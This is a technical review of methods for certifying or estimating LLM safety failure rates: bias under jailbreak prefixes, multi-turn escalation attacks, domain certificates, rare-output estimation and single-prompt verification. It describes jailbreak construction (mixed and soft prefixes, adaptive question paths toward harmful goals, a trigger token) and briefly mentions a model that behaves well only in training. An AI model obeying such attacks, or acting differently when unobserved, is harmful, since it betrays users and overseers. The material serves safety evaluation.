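Chaudhary and colleagues built LLMCert-B, a certifier, to measure how often a model treats demographic groups differently. Detecting this requires comparing responses, so each member of the input set is a group of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. In one pair, the model must complete the same sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. The set excludes prompts where the demographic group should affect the answer, such as a question about preparing to become a parent.

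For each pair, the certifier draws a random prefix, puts it in front of both prompts, runs the model on each, and asks a bias detector to compare the replies. It does this 50 times and computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of an unbiased result. The prompts stay fixed and all the variation comes from the prefix. Chaudhary and colleagues use three prefix distributions:

- The random prefix is a fixed number of tokens, each drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary.
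- The mixed prefix starts from a well-known jailbreak, inserts randomly chosen instructions from other jailbreaks, and occasionally replaces a token with a random one.
- The soft prefix is the embedding of the same jailbreak with random noise added to every coordinate. It requires a model that accepts embeddings directly, so they could test it only on open models.

They certified nine models on 250 pairs about men and women in various professions. The table shows the average ends of the intervals for six of the models, along with two ordinary test results for comparison:

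| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, unaltered jailbreak | Random prefix | Mixed prefix | Soft prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% | – |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 89.4% | 93–100% | 90–99% | 73–89% |
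| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% | 30–52% |

The models look identical with random prefixes. Their intervals start at 92% or 93%, which is nearly the best that 50 samples can give. But they range from almost always unbiased to mostly biased when the prefixes are mixed. GPT-4 resisted the unaltered jailbreak almost every time, so a test with only that jailbreak would have missed the biased replies that variations on it produced in somewhere between 4% and 20% of cases.

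Variation can also make an attack weaker. On 48 pairs about racial stereotypes, Mistral 7B was unbiased 72.9% of the time with the unaltered jailbreak, but the interval for that rate was 85–99% with mixed prefixes. A certificate for a distribution of prompts built around a jailbreak therefore doesn't bound the failure rate for the jailbreak itself.

Chaudhary and colleagues note that the random-prefix distribution gives some probability to every jailbreak of the chosen length, including those nobody has discovered. But a guarantee over a distribution can provide almost no information about a particular prompt in it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prefix of 20 tokens, each string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. If a billion of those strings were jailbreaks that always worked, 50 samples would almost certainly miss all of them. The guarantee should therefore be judged by how much probability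 the distribution gives to the prompts people worry about, not by whether it includes them.

Because of the embedding gap, the soft-prefix results in the last column describe inputs that a person at a keyboard can't produce.

The intervals are also computed as if the bias detector were always correct, although it agreed with human judgements in only 76% of cases. That level of agreement is enough to distinguish Mistral from Claude, but too low to make a difference of a few percentage points reliable. Refusals also count as unbiased, so GPT-4 often satisfied the property on the stereotype prompts by declining to answer.

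### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's input includes its own earlier replies. At the third turn, for example, the model receives three questions and its replies to the first two. The developer can choose the questions, but nobody can write down the full inputs without running the model, because it generates the replies. The same questions therefore produce different inputs for two models, and often for two runs of the same model.

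Wang and colleagues deal with this by defining a distribution only over the user's side of the conversation. Their certifier, C3LLM, samples the questions from this distribution, and the model under test supplies the replies. A conversation fails if GPT-4o classifies any reply as revealing the dangerous information that the simulated user seeks.

They took 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions that were related to it but less harmful, and Wang and colleagues kept 100 of them. They then joined two questions by an edge in a graph if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was between 0.4 and 0.8, close enough to be related but not near-duplicates. Each conversation has five different questions, so there are about nine billion possible sequences for each goal. Wang and colleagues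 sampled 50 from each of four distributions:

- Random questions ignore the edges. Each question has a 20% chance of a jailbreak prefix, so about two thirds of the conversations contain at least one.
- A path moves along edges, so that each question is related to the one before it.
- A targeted path must also end on a question close to the harmful goal.
- An adaptive path depends on the model's behaviour. If the model answers, the next question is more likely to be closer to the goal. If it refuses, the next question is more likely to be further away.

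The table shows 95% intervals for the chance that a cybercrime conversation fails. Each endpoint is the median over the 40 goals. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
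| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

The distribution that caused the most failures in DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large caused the fewest in gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4. The latter two mostly resisted the known jailbreaks but failed more often on a series of related questions. Testing Claude with only the first distribution would have given a failure rate of about 3% to 20%, while targeted or adaptive paths gave about 20% to 47%. Nova's low failure rates are largely due to built-in guardrails, which often block unsafe content.

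Wang and colleagues found that a model may refuse a question on its own but answer it in the middle of a conversation, even if the other questions aren't directly related to it. Earlier turns can also make the harmful goal clearer, so a vague follow-up gets a specific answer. A certificate for single messages therefore doesn't hold for conversations.

They also compared their lower bounds with the share of single questions that drew a dangerous answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound was more than five percentage points higher in 157 of the 160 cybercrime cases (40 goals with four distributions each). Part of this difference arises because a conversation contains several questions. If each question has a one-in-five chance of drawing a dangerous answer, a five-question conversation will draw at least one 67% of the time, even if earlier questions don't affect later answers. The five-question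 sequences that the language models originally wrote are a fairer comparison. The lower bound exceeded their failure rate by more than five percentage points in only 22 of the 160 cases.

Wang and colleagues also convert failure rates into numbers of conversations, saying that an interval of 40–60% implies that at least 40% of possible sequences can produce a catastrophic answer. This follows if every sequence is equally likely, but in the three path distributions some sequences are more likely than others. For example, a path through questions with few neighbours is more likely than a path through questions with many. The certificates for paths therefore bound the total probability of failure, not the number of sequences that can fail.

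The adaptive distribution raises another difficulty, because it depends on the model. A model that refuses often will be asked different questions than one that answers everything. The attacker's strategy stays the same across models, so the certificate bounds how often that strategy succeeds. Defining the input set by the attacker's strategy seems sensible for conversations, since it works even when nobody can predict the model's replies.

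### Programs that sample prompts

The definitions behind LLMCert-B and C3LLM are hard to reuse because each is specific to its own experiment. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues present a small programming language for writing such definitions. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and edges carry text. It samples some nodes with probabilities the programmer chooses, fills in a template to make a prompt, runs the model, and records whether the response was acceptable. Lumos repeats the program n times and computes the bounds.

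For the shop's chatbot, the nodes could hold openings such as "are you a" and nouns such as "robot". The program would join an opening to a noun, add a spelling mistake with some probability, and check whether the reply discloses that the chatbot is a machine. Editing only a few lines would turn single questions into conversations, or add a customer who asks again after an evasive reply. Lumos can also express the C3LLM and LLMCert-B distributions, including conversations in which the next question depends on the last reply.

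The program defines the input distribution exactly, and other people can read and criticise it. They can see, for example, how often it adds a spelling mistake. That frequency matters as much as the list of questions. If the chatbot fails on every misspelled question and on no others, its failure rate is 1% when the program misspells 1% of questions and 50% when it misspells half of them, even though the set of possible prompts is the same.

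Lumos also specifies what independent sampling requires from outside tools, such as a judge or a model that rewrites prompts. A tool must keep no memory between runs, so a language model judge needs a fresh session for each run. The tool must also behave the same way throughout the test. A judge accessed through a commercial interface could break this second requirement if its provider updated it during the test, and the developer might not notice.

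Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to write what they describe as the first safety specifications for models that interpret images in driving scenes. Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe responses with at least 90% probability for right turns in rain. In another test, they combined random prompts with a verifier that analyses the possible answers to a single prompt. They found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts came from an adversarial distribution.

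Both results are lower bounds on failure, so the distribution only has to be one that people accept as realistic or that an attacker could easily reproduce. To support a claim that a driving model is safe, the program would have to meet a much stricter standard and generate rare scenes as often as they occur on real roads.

### A worst-case claim about conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) returns to worst-case guarantees, now for conversations. At each turn, the attacker sees the state of the conversation and chooses a message within a small number of character edits, usually five, of a reference message. The paper aims to give a lower bound on the chance that all k turns stay safe, whichever permitted messages the attacker chooses.

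The simplest bound multiplies the per-turn probabilities. If the chatbot stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, the bound falls to about 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty.

To improve on the bound pᵏ, Liu and colleagues represent the conversation so far as an embedding and assume that the embeddings divide into a safe region and an unsafe one. They say a chatbot has safety persistence β if, from every safe point and for every permitted message, the conversation has a probability of at least β of staying safe and keeping a given fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. They prove that k turns are then safe with a probability of at least βᵏ, which they say is a better bound than pᵏ whenever β is greater than p.

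β can never be greater than p, because staying safe and keeping a distance is at most as likely as staying safe, and the same holds in the worst case. The theorem is therefore correct but never improves on simple multiplication. Liu and colleagues report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78 for Llama 2, but β can exceed p there only because both numbers are estimates.

Their other idea is to sort conversations into four groups by embedding and bound the safety of staying in a group separately from the safety of moving to another. The formula that combines both ideas multiplies the bound from the groups alone by β once for every move between groups, so its result can't be higher than that bound. Yet for five turns with Llama 2, they report 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for the groups alone, which can't both follow from the formulas with the same inputs.

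The theorems also require the lowest probability over every conversation in a group and every permitted message, but Liu and colleagues only estimate these values, using 100 samples per group. The reported values aren't certificates, because a Clopper-Pearson bound on those samples limits the average failure rate over the sampled conversations and messages but not the worst-case rate, which the attacker will look for.

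Those values are 0.55 for GPT-4o over five turns and 0.32 over ten, and for Llama 2 they fall to 0.02 over twenty. Liu and colleagues also used hand-written templates to test attacks that escalate from innocent questions to harmful ones over several turns. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn attacks and 62% of the ten-turn ones. They take this as confirmation that the bounds hold in practice, but attacks weaker than the worst case can't confirm a bound on the worst case, because any bound below the observed safety rates would have passed the same test. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee covers only small edits, not attacks that change the meaning of the messages.

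### Failures too rare to sample

To show by sampling that a model's failure rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need three billion samples without a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask whether another method could estimate such rates with far fewer samples. They argue that failures this rare matter because a deployed model may handle many more inputs than it was trained on, and because inputs that were rare in training may become common later, especially if an attacker chooses them.

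They wrote eight distributions as exact formulas. Each one fixes a length of 21 to 34 tokens and draws the token at each position independently. One produces hexadecimal strings and another produces capitalised words from computer code. Two produce Python tokens, one starting with "if" and the other ending with a colon. Two draw words according to their frequency, one in English and the other in Spanish. Of the last two, one produces text of a person screaming in capital letters and the other produces a list that pairs letters with words.

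The "failure" is also simple and occurs when the model's most probable next token is a particular target token. Wu and Hilton ran three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution, then chose targets that had appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, which is usually too few to see a target even once. If the target never appears in those runs, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its probability is about one in 22,000. This bound is correct, but it is the same whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

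Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the failure is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes every failing input 10,000 times as likely. One sample in a hundred will then fail. Counting each failure as 1/10,000 gives 0.01 × 1/10,000, which is the original one in a million.

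The first method raises the probability of tokens that seem to push the model towards the target, treating each position separately. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high score for the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps of this walk from the automated attack GCG.

The other two methods record numbers inside the model, or its output scores, on ordinary samples and extrapolate to rarer cases instead of looking for failing inputs. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal vector for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This would be accurate if the two parts were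 independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate, and which punishes underestimates more heavily. Lower is better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
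|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. That accuracy is useful when the possible answers span four orders of magnitude, but it is far from a guarantee. Wu and Hilton also improved the estimates by adjusting them with a formula fitted to other targets whose true probabilities they knew. A developer trying to estimate an unknown failure rate can't do this.

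Although importance sampling did best, Wu and Hilton are more interested in the methods that extrapolate. Importance sampling works only if it finds failing inputs, so it's at least as hard as attacking the model, and it can give an estimate of zero when the failures are hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if we treat the outputs as random.

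Parulekar and Liu (2026) followed this up in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* with another method that works inside the model. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million probability is the product of six one-in-ten probabilities. The method starts with internal vectors typical of the distribution. In each round, it keeps the vectors that come closest to producing the target, makes randomly altered copies of them, and raises the score required in the next round. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round.

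They also introduced a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both errors counted about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. For a safety claim, an overestimate is usually more useful than an underestimate.

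Parulekar and Liu state that their method isn't formal certification. It assumes a particular shape for the distribution of internal vectors, and some of the vectors it creates may not correspond to any text. They tested it on the same three small transformers. The reference values are uncertain too, since a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%.

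The distributions in these experiments are specified exactly but are unlike anything a user would write. Even the English one produces random lists of words, because each token is drawn independently. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to supply more natural inputs. They also suggest defining failure as something more complicated than a single token, such as code that another language model classifies as containing a bug. Neither paper tests these extensions.

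### When deployment differs from testing

Suppose a developer has bounded the failure rate under a test distribution D, but the deployed chatbot receives prompts from a different distribution D′. Let f(x) be the chance that the chatbot fails on prompt x. If D′ gives no prompt more than c times the probability that D gives it, then:

> failure rate under D′ = Σ D′(x) f(x) ≤ Σ c·D(x) f(x) = c × failure rate under D

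So the failure rate can rise at most c-fold. It rises by the full factor when all the failures are among the prompts whose probability grew the most. The table applies this to a chatbot with 300 clean samples, and therefore a bound of about 1% under D:

| What changes after testing | c | Bound in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt becomes more than three times as common | 3 | 3% |
| Misspelled questions rise from 1% to 50% of the total | 50 | 50% |
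| An attacker repeats one of 100,000 equally likely questions | 100,000 | None |
| An attacker repeats one of 10⁹⁴ equally likely prefixes | 10⁹⁴ | None |

A moderate change in how customers write is therefore tolerable if the tested failure rate is low enough. Sampling from real traffic would help keep c small for ordinary users. But an attacker who always sends the same prompt x gives it a probability of 1, so c = 1/D(x). If D leaves x out altogether, no value of c is large enough. Even without a determined attacker, c can become large when somebody publishes a jailbreak and thousands of people copy it.

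For a small finite set, a low enough failure rate amounts to a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the 100,000 strings of the robot-question grammar are equally likely, and a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question. One failing string would mean a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, so any lower rate means no string fails. But showing this by random sampling would take about 300,000 samples with no failures, and the developer could instead test every string once.

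Wu and Hilton consider a model that looks for signs that it has been deployed and behaves well only in training, so even the developer's own tests would be misleading. They suggest searching for catastrophic behaviour under a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment. This keeps c finite, but c could still be astronomically large. With prefixes of 20 tokens, limiting an attacker to a 1% success rate would require a failure rate below 10⁻⁹⁶ under D, while the experiments so far stop at 10⁻⁹.

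A low upper bound on the failure rate is evidence of safety only under the tested distribution D, or one close to it. The bound offers limited protection even against an attacker who samples from D. If the true failure rate equals the 95% confidence bound from n samples without a failure, another n attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. After 300 samples without a failure, the developer therefore can't rule out that an attacker with a few hundred attempts will succeed.

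A high lower bound on failure is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the attack already works. Anyone can run the same sampler without knowing which prompts fail or why. With a failure rate of 72%, the lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 in the table above, two conversations would produce at least one failure 92% of the time.

The danger is real only if the judge is right and people can send the sampled inputs. Mistral 7B, for example, did poorly with soft prefixes. People who run the open model on their own computers can exploit this because they can feed it any vectors they like, but someone who can only type into a chat window can't.

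## Can a guarantee cover every possible prompt, or only a single one?

The set of all prompts and a set containing a single prompt both have exact boundaries that don't depend on a judge, an embedding or a sampler. Researchers have proved guarantees over both kinds of set for large language models. A guarantee over all prompts covers anything an attacker could write, but its property has to make sense whatever the user asks. Almost any property that a program can check will work for a single prompt, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other prompts, even the same question with a comma added.

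### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject. A health chatbot should answer health questions and never explain how to commit tax fraud, even to a user with a clever jailbreak. Let F be the set of forbidden responses, and write M(y|x) for the chance that the chatbot answers prompt x with exactly the text y. The chatbot has a domain certificate at level ε if:

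> M(y|x) ≤ ε, for every prompt x and every response y in F

A guarantee over every prompt must hold for gibberish and for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. The erase-and-check guarantee covers only harmful prompts with a limited number of added tokens.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is an ordinary, capable language model. G, the guide, is a much smaller model that they train from scratch on text from the permitted subject only. The chatbot then answers a prompt x in four steps:

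1. L writes a candidate response y, which is N tokens long.
2. VALID computes L(y|x), the probability that L writes y in reply to x, and G(y), the probability that G writes y with no prompt at all.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), the chatbot sends y.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total. If every candidate fails, the chatbot abstains.

The developer chooses k. With k = 1, L may give each token twice the probability that G gives it, on average. Emde and colleagues prove that the resulting chatbot satisfies:

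> M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y), for every prompt x

On any one try, L generates y with probability L(y|x). If this probability is greater than 2^(kN)·G(y), VALID rejects y, so the chatbot can't send it. Otherwise, the chance of sending y on that try is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Summing this limit over the T tries proves the bound.

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side because G never receives it, so an attacker can change L(y|x) by rewording the prompt but can't change G(y).

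This makes the usual kind of attack backfire. Emde and colleagues suppose that VALID rejects "The cow drinks milk" as an answer to "What does a cow drink?" Asking the chatbot to repeat the sentence doesn't help, because L is then even more likely to write it, which makes the ratio worse. A vaguer question, such as "Which animal drinks milk?", may get the sentence accepted, but only because L would seldom write it in reply.

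### When the bound restricts anything

With k = 1, T = 1 and a response of N = 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is about a million. If G gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻³⁴. If G gives each token a probability of 0.5, the bound is 1, which every probability already satisfies.

In general, the bound is T·(2ᵏ·g)ᴺ, where g is the geometric mean of the per-token probabilities under G. The bound falls with length if g is below 2⁻ᵏ. If g is higher than that, the theorem is still true but gives no information about y.

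A k of 1 would probably reject too many good answers. For medical questions, Emde and colleagues found that k = 5.35 best separated permitted from forbidden text, rejecting 99% of the forbidden responses and 1% of the permitted ones. That setting lets L give each token about 41 times the probability that G does. The bound in the first example then rises from 10⁻³⁴ to about 10⁻⁸.

### What the certificate costs in good answers

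Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news, and medical questions. For medicine, L was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and G was a 184-million-parameter model that they trained on PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions and answers. The forbidden responses came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical topics removed.

With k set to reject 10% of the good responses, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for at least 95% of the forbidden responses on all three subjects. For a typical forbidden response in the medical test, the bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability L gave that response under an ordinary prompt.

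A domain certificate needs a low bound on every forbidden response. To bring every bound below 10⁻⁵ in the medical test, VALID had to reject 15% of the good answers. The score on PubMedQA's test questions, which counts only correct answers that VALID accepts, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With every bound below 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%.

The method did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. It scored 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% even at ε = 1, which places no limit on the worst forbidden response. Emde and colleagues found that G assigns a low probability to many MMLU answers because they differ from the PubMedQA text it was trained on. So the permitted subject is in practice text that resembles G's training data, which leaves out much correct medical text. They expect that training G on exam-style questions would help.

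Allowing five tries instead of one also helps. It roughly halved the rejections of good answers in most settings, and it raises the bound only fivefold.

The company could also drop L and deploy a small specialist model, which could discuss little else but would answer badly. On a toy task of rearranging characters, a model like G produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger general model.

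### The vagueness moves from inputs to outputs

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, but a company cares about the chance of getting any of them. Suppose a chatbot explains tax fraud in every reply but chooses at random between two equally good words at 34 points in the text. Each of its 2³⁴ possible replies has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the chatbot has a domain certificate at 10⁻¹⁰ even though every reply is forbidden.

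VALID would probably reject those replies because they are improbable under G, but the certificate alone doesn't exclude them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all of F is impractical, since F is enormous and nobody can describe it precisely. Their advice on choosing ε doesn't fully reflect this. They suggest that a company that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹. This is right for one particular response, but if a thousand different responses were all at the limit, the certificate would allow about 300 forbidden responses a year.

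For responses of a fixed length of N tokens, summing both sides of the theorem's inequality over F shows that the total chance of a forbidden response is at most 2^(kN)·T times the chance that G produces one. With k = 1, T = 1 and N = 20, this bound is informative if G writes forbidden text less than once in a million attempts, which a developer could check by sampling from G. With k = 5.35, G would have to do so less than once in 10³² attempts, which is too rare to check by sampling.

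The certificates in the experiments also cover only a finite dataset of forbidden responses, because nobody can list all of F. Emde and colleagues report the highest bound among the responses in that dataset, but a forbidden response outside it may have a higher bound.

Emde and colleagues had to use some judgement in building the dataset. In the medical test, they removed answers such as "10 million people every year", which could describe a disease as easily as a migration, and concentrated on responses of at least ten tokens. In the news test, meaningless text such as a repeated place name had the highest bounds, so they reported the 99.99th percentile as the maximum. Both choices are reasonable, but they are decisions about what counts as forbidden, and other developers might decide differently. Emde and colleagues advise asking whether an attacker would want the response and whether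 it could hurt anyone. By these criteria, a company could forbid its health chatbot from writing a harmless love poem, because people might use the chatbot as a free source of poetry.

So the input set is now exact, and the line between safe and unsafe outputs is vague. This is often a good trade, since the developer no longer has to predict how attackers will phrase their prompts. But the developer still needs a way to judge outputs. *C-SafeGen* (2026), another method for certifying generated text, bounds a risk score from a guardrail model, so its guarantee is only as meaningful as that model's scores.

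*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds how often a judge makes mistakes. The bound applies to one combination of generator, decoding settings, system prompt and prompt distribution, so it can't support a claim about every prompt. The distribution may include jailbreaks, but it has to stay the same after certification.

### Properties that ignore the question

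A domain certificate forbids the same responses whatever the user asks, but many safety properties depend on the prompt. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often a tax report is due. G assigns a high probability to this answer because a tax adviser would plausibly write it, so VALID may also accept it as the answer to "How often should I shower?" They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answers, which would let G distinguish the two cases.

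The shop's duty to disclose that its chatbot is a machine also depends on what the user asks, so no list of forbidden outputs can express it.

VALID also would do little to help the hospital that wants to rule out lethal doses. "Take twelve tablets" and "Take two tablets" are both medical text, and a small guide model, G, may assign them about the same probability. Emde and colleagues say that G often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They conclude that VALID can keep a model from producing text on other subjects but probably can't align it.

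### Every response to one prompt

At the other extreme, the developer fixes a single prompt and asks how likely the model is to give an unacceptable response. The embedding-based verifiers described earlier only scale to models with tens of millions of parameters because they have to follow a region of inputs through every layer. With a single prompt, a verifier can run the model normally and read off the exact probability of every next token, so the model's size hardly matters. The total probability of an unacceptable response is still hard to compute because there are so many possible responses.

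*BEAVER* arranges the responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds a token. Running the model once at any point in the tree gives the probability of each next token. The verifier keeps three totals: the probability of complete responses that satisfy the property, the probability of those that violate it, and the probability of everything it hasn't resolved. The chance that a response satisfies the property is at least the first total, in case everything unresolved turns out to violate it, and at most the first plus the third, in case everything unresolved satisfies it.

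In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the property forbids any response containing "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". The verifier always explores the most probable unresolved branch next. It finds three complete acceptable responses with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one violation, "rm -rf /home", with a probability of 0.09. After eight runs of the model, no unresolved branch has a probability above 0.08, so the verifier stops. The chance of an acceptable response is then between 0.58 and 0.91.

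These bounds are deterministic, so they need no confidence level, and they are valid whenever the verifier stops. *BEAVER* also proves that no verifier of this kind can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer runs.

Some violations are permanent. Once a response contains "rm", every continuation of it will too, so the verifier can immediately count the whole branch as bad. In the example, this saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

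The main experiments used five open-weight models and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with an adversarial system prompt. The properties were that the response doesn't reveal an email address from a leaked collection, doesn't match a set of rules for insecure code, and doesn't score 0.5 or more on a toxicity classifier. A prompt counts as risky if the chance of a violation is proved to be above 10%, as safe if it is proved to be at most 10%, and as open otherwise:

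| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

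For comparison, a second verifier drew random responses and added up their exact probabilities. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the model runs. Random sampling repeatedly runs the model on the same likely openings, and drawing a response a second time adds nothing to the total.

A model that gives a toxic reply one time in ten still counts as "safe" here. A developer can set a stricter standard, but proving safety is harder than proving risk because a model may have thousands of ways to word a polite refusal, each too improbable for the verifier to reach, and all of them stay in the unresolved total. For Qwen3 4B on insecure code, lowering the stopping probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of unresolved prompts from 176 to 99 but took 28 times as many runs.

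### What a single-prompt proof leaves out

Responses in these experiments were limited to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. The verifier treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so the proof doesn't cover a reply that becomes toxic at the fortieth token. Longer responses have many more branches, which *BEAVER* identifies as the main obstacle to scaling.

The proof also depends on how the chatbot picks its tokens. The main results are for sampling directly from the model's probabilities. When Qwen3 4B always picked the most probable token, the verifier resolved all 300 prompts on insecure code, classifying 85 as risky and 215 as safe. A developer should therefore verify the settings that the deployed chatbot uses, which usually also takes less computation.

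Models that reason before they answer are harder to cover because their reasoning is far too long to explore as a tree. The experiments instead sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and verified only the answer that follows each chain. For one such model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. The guarantee for a single prompt then becomes partly statistical again, because it depends on which chains the developer sampled.

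The verifier needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, though a company can run it on its own models.

### Proving that rare harm is possible

If harmful responses are very rare, a developer may at least want to prove that they can occur. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a valid lower bound on the chance of a harmful response even if they have explored little of the tree, because finding more harmful branches can only increase the total.

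Guesswork can direct the search without weakening the proof. The method compares the model's internal vectors on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, takes the average difference as a "harmful direction", and explores branches that are both probable and aligned with it. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harmful output and the bound is lower, but still valid.

In one test, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found no harmful responses, which gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for the chance of harm. With the same budget, the search proved that this chance was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. The search also returns the harmful responses, which the developer can use for further training. In one experiment, it found a strange, improbable token, "IAA", after which the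 model answered harmfully.

A lower bound can show that a model isn't perfectly safe on a prompt, but not that it is safe enough. In the Llama test, the true chance could be anything from about one in two million to one in twenty. Some of the proved bounds are also too small to matter, such as 3.59 × 10⁻³⁴ for Phi-4 at one low-randomness setting.

Most of these tests used a crude definition of harm. A response counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names or, in another test, mentioned any of three software packages. A refusal that mentioned one of them would therefore also count as harmful.

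*BEAVER* compares the two methods on 50 prompts per task, using its own implementation of the search and giving both methods the same budget. For Gemma 3 on toxicity, the search proved that 20 prompts had more than a 10% chance of a violation, and BEAVER proved this for 47. But Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations.

### Why many single proofs don't cover the paraphrases

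Suppose a verifier proves that the shop's chatbot discloses that it is a machine with at least 99% probability when a customer types "Are you a machine?" If the customer leaves out the question mark, the model computes a new set of probabilities at every step. The proof doesn't limit how much these can differ from the old ones, because the verifier ran the model only on the original text. Similar prompts may often get similar responses, but the proof doesn't establish this.

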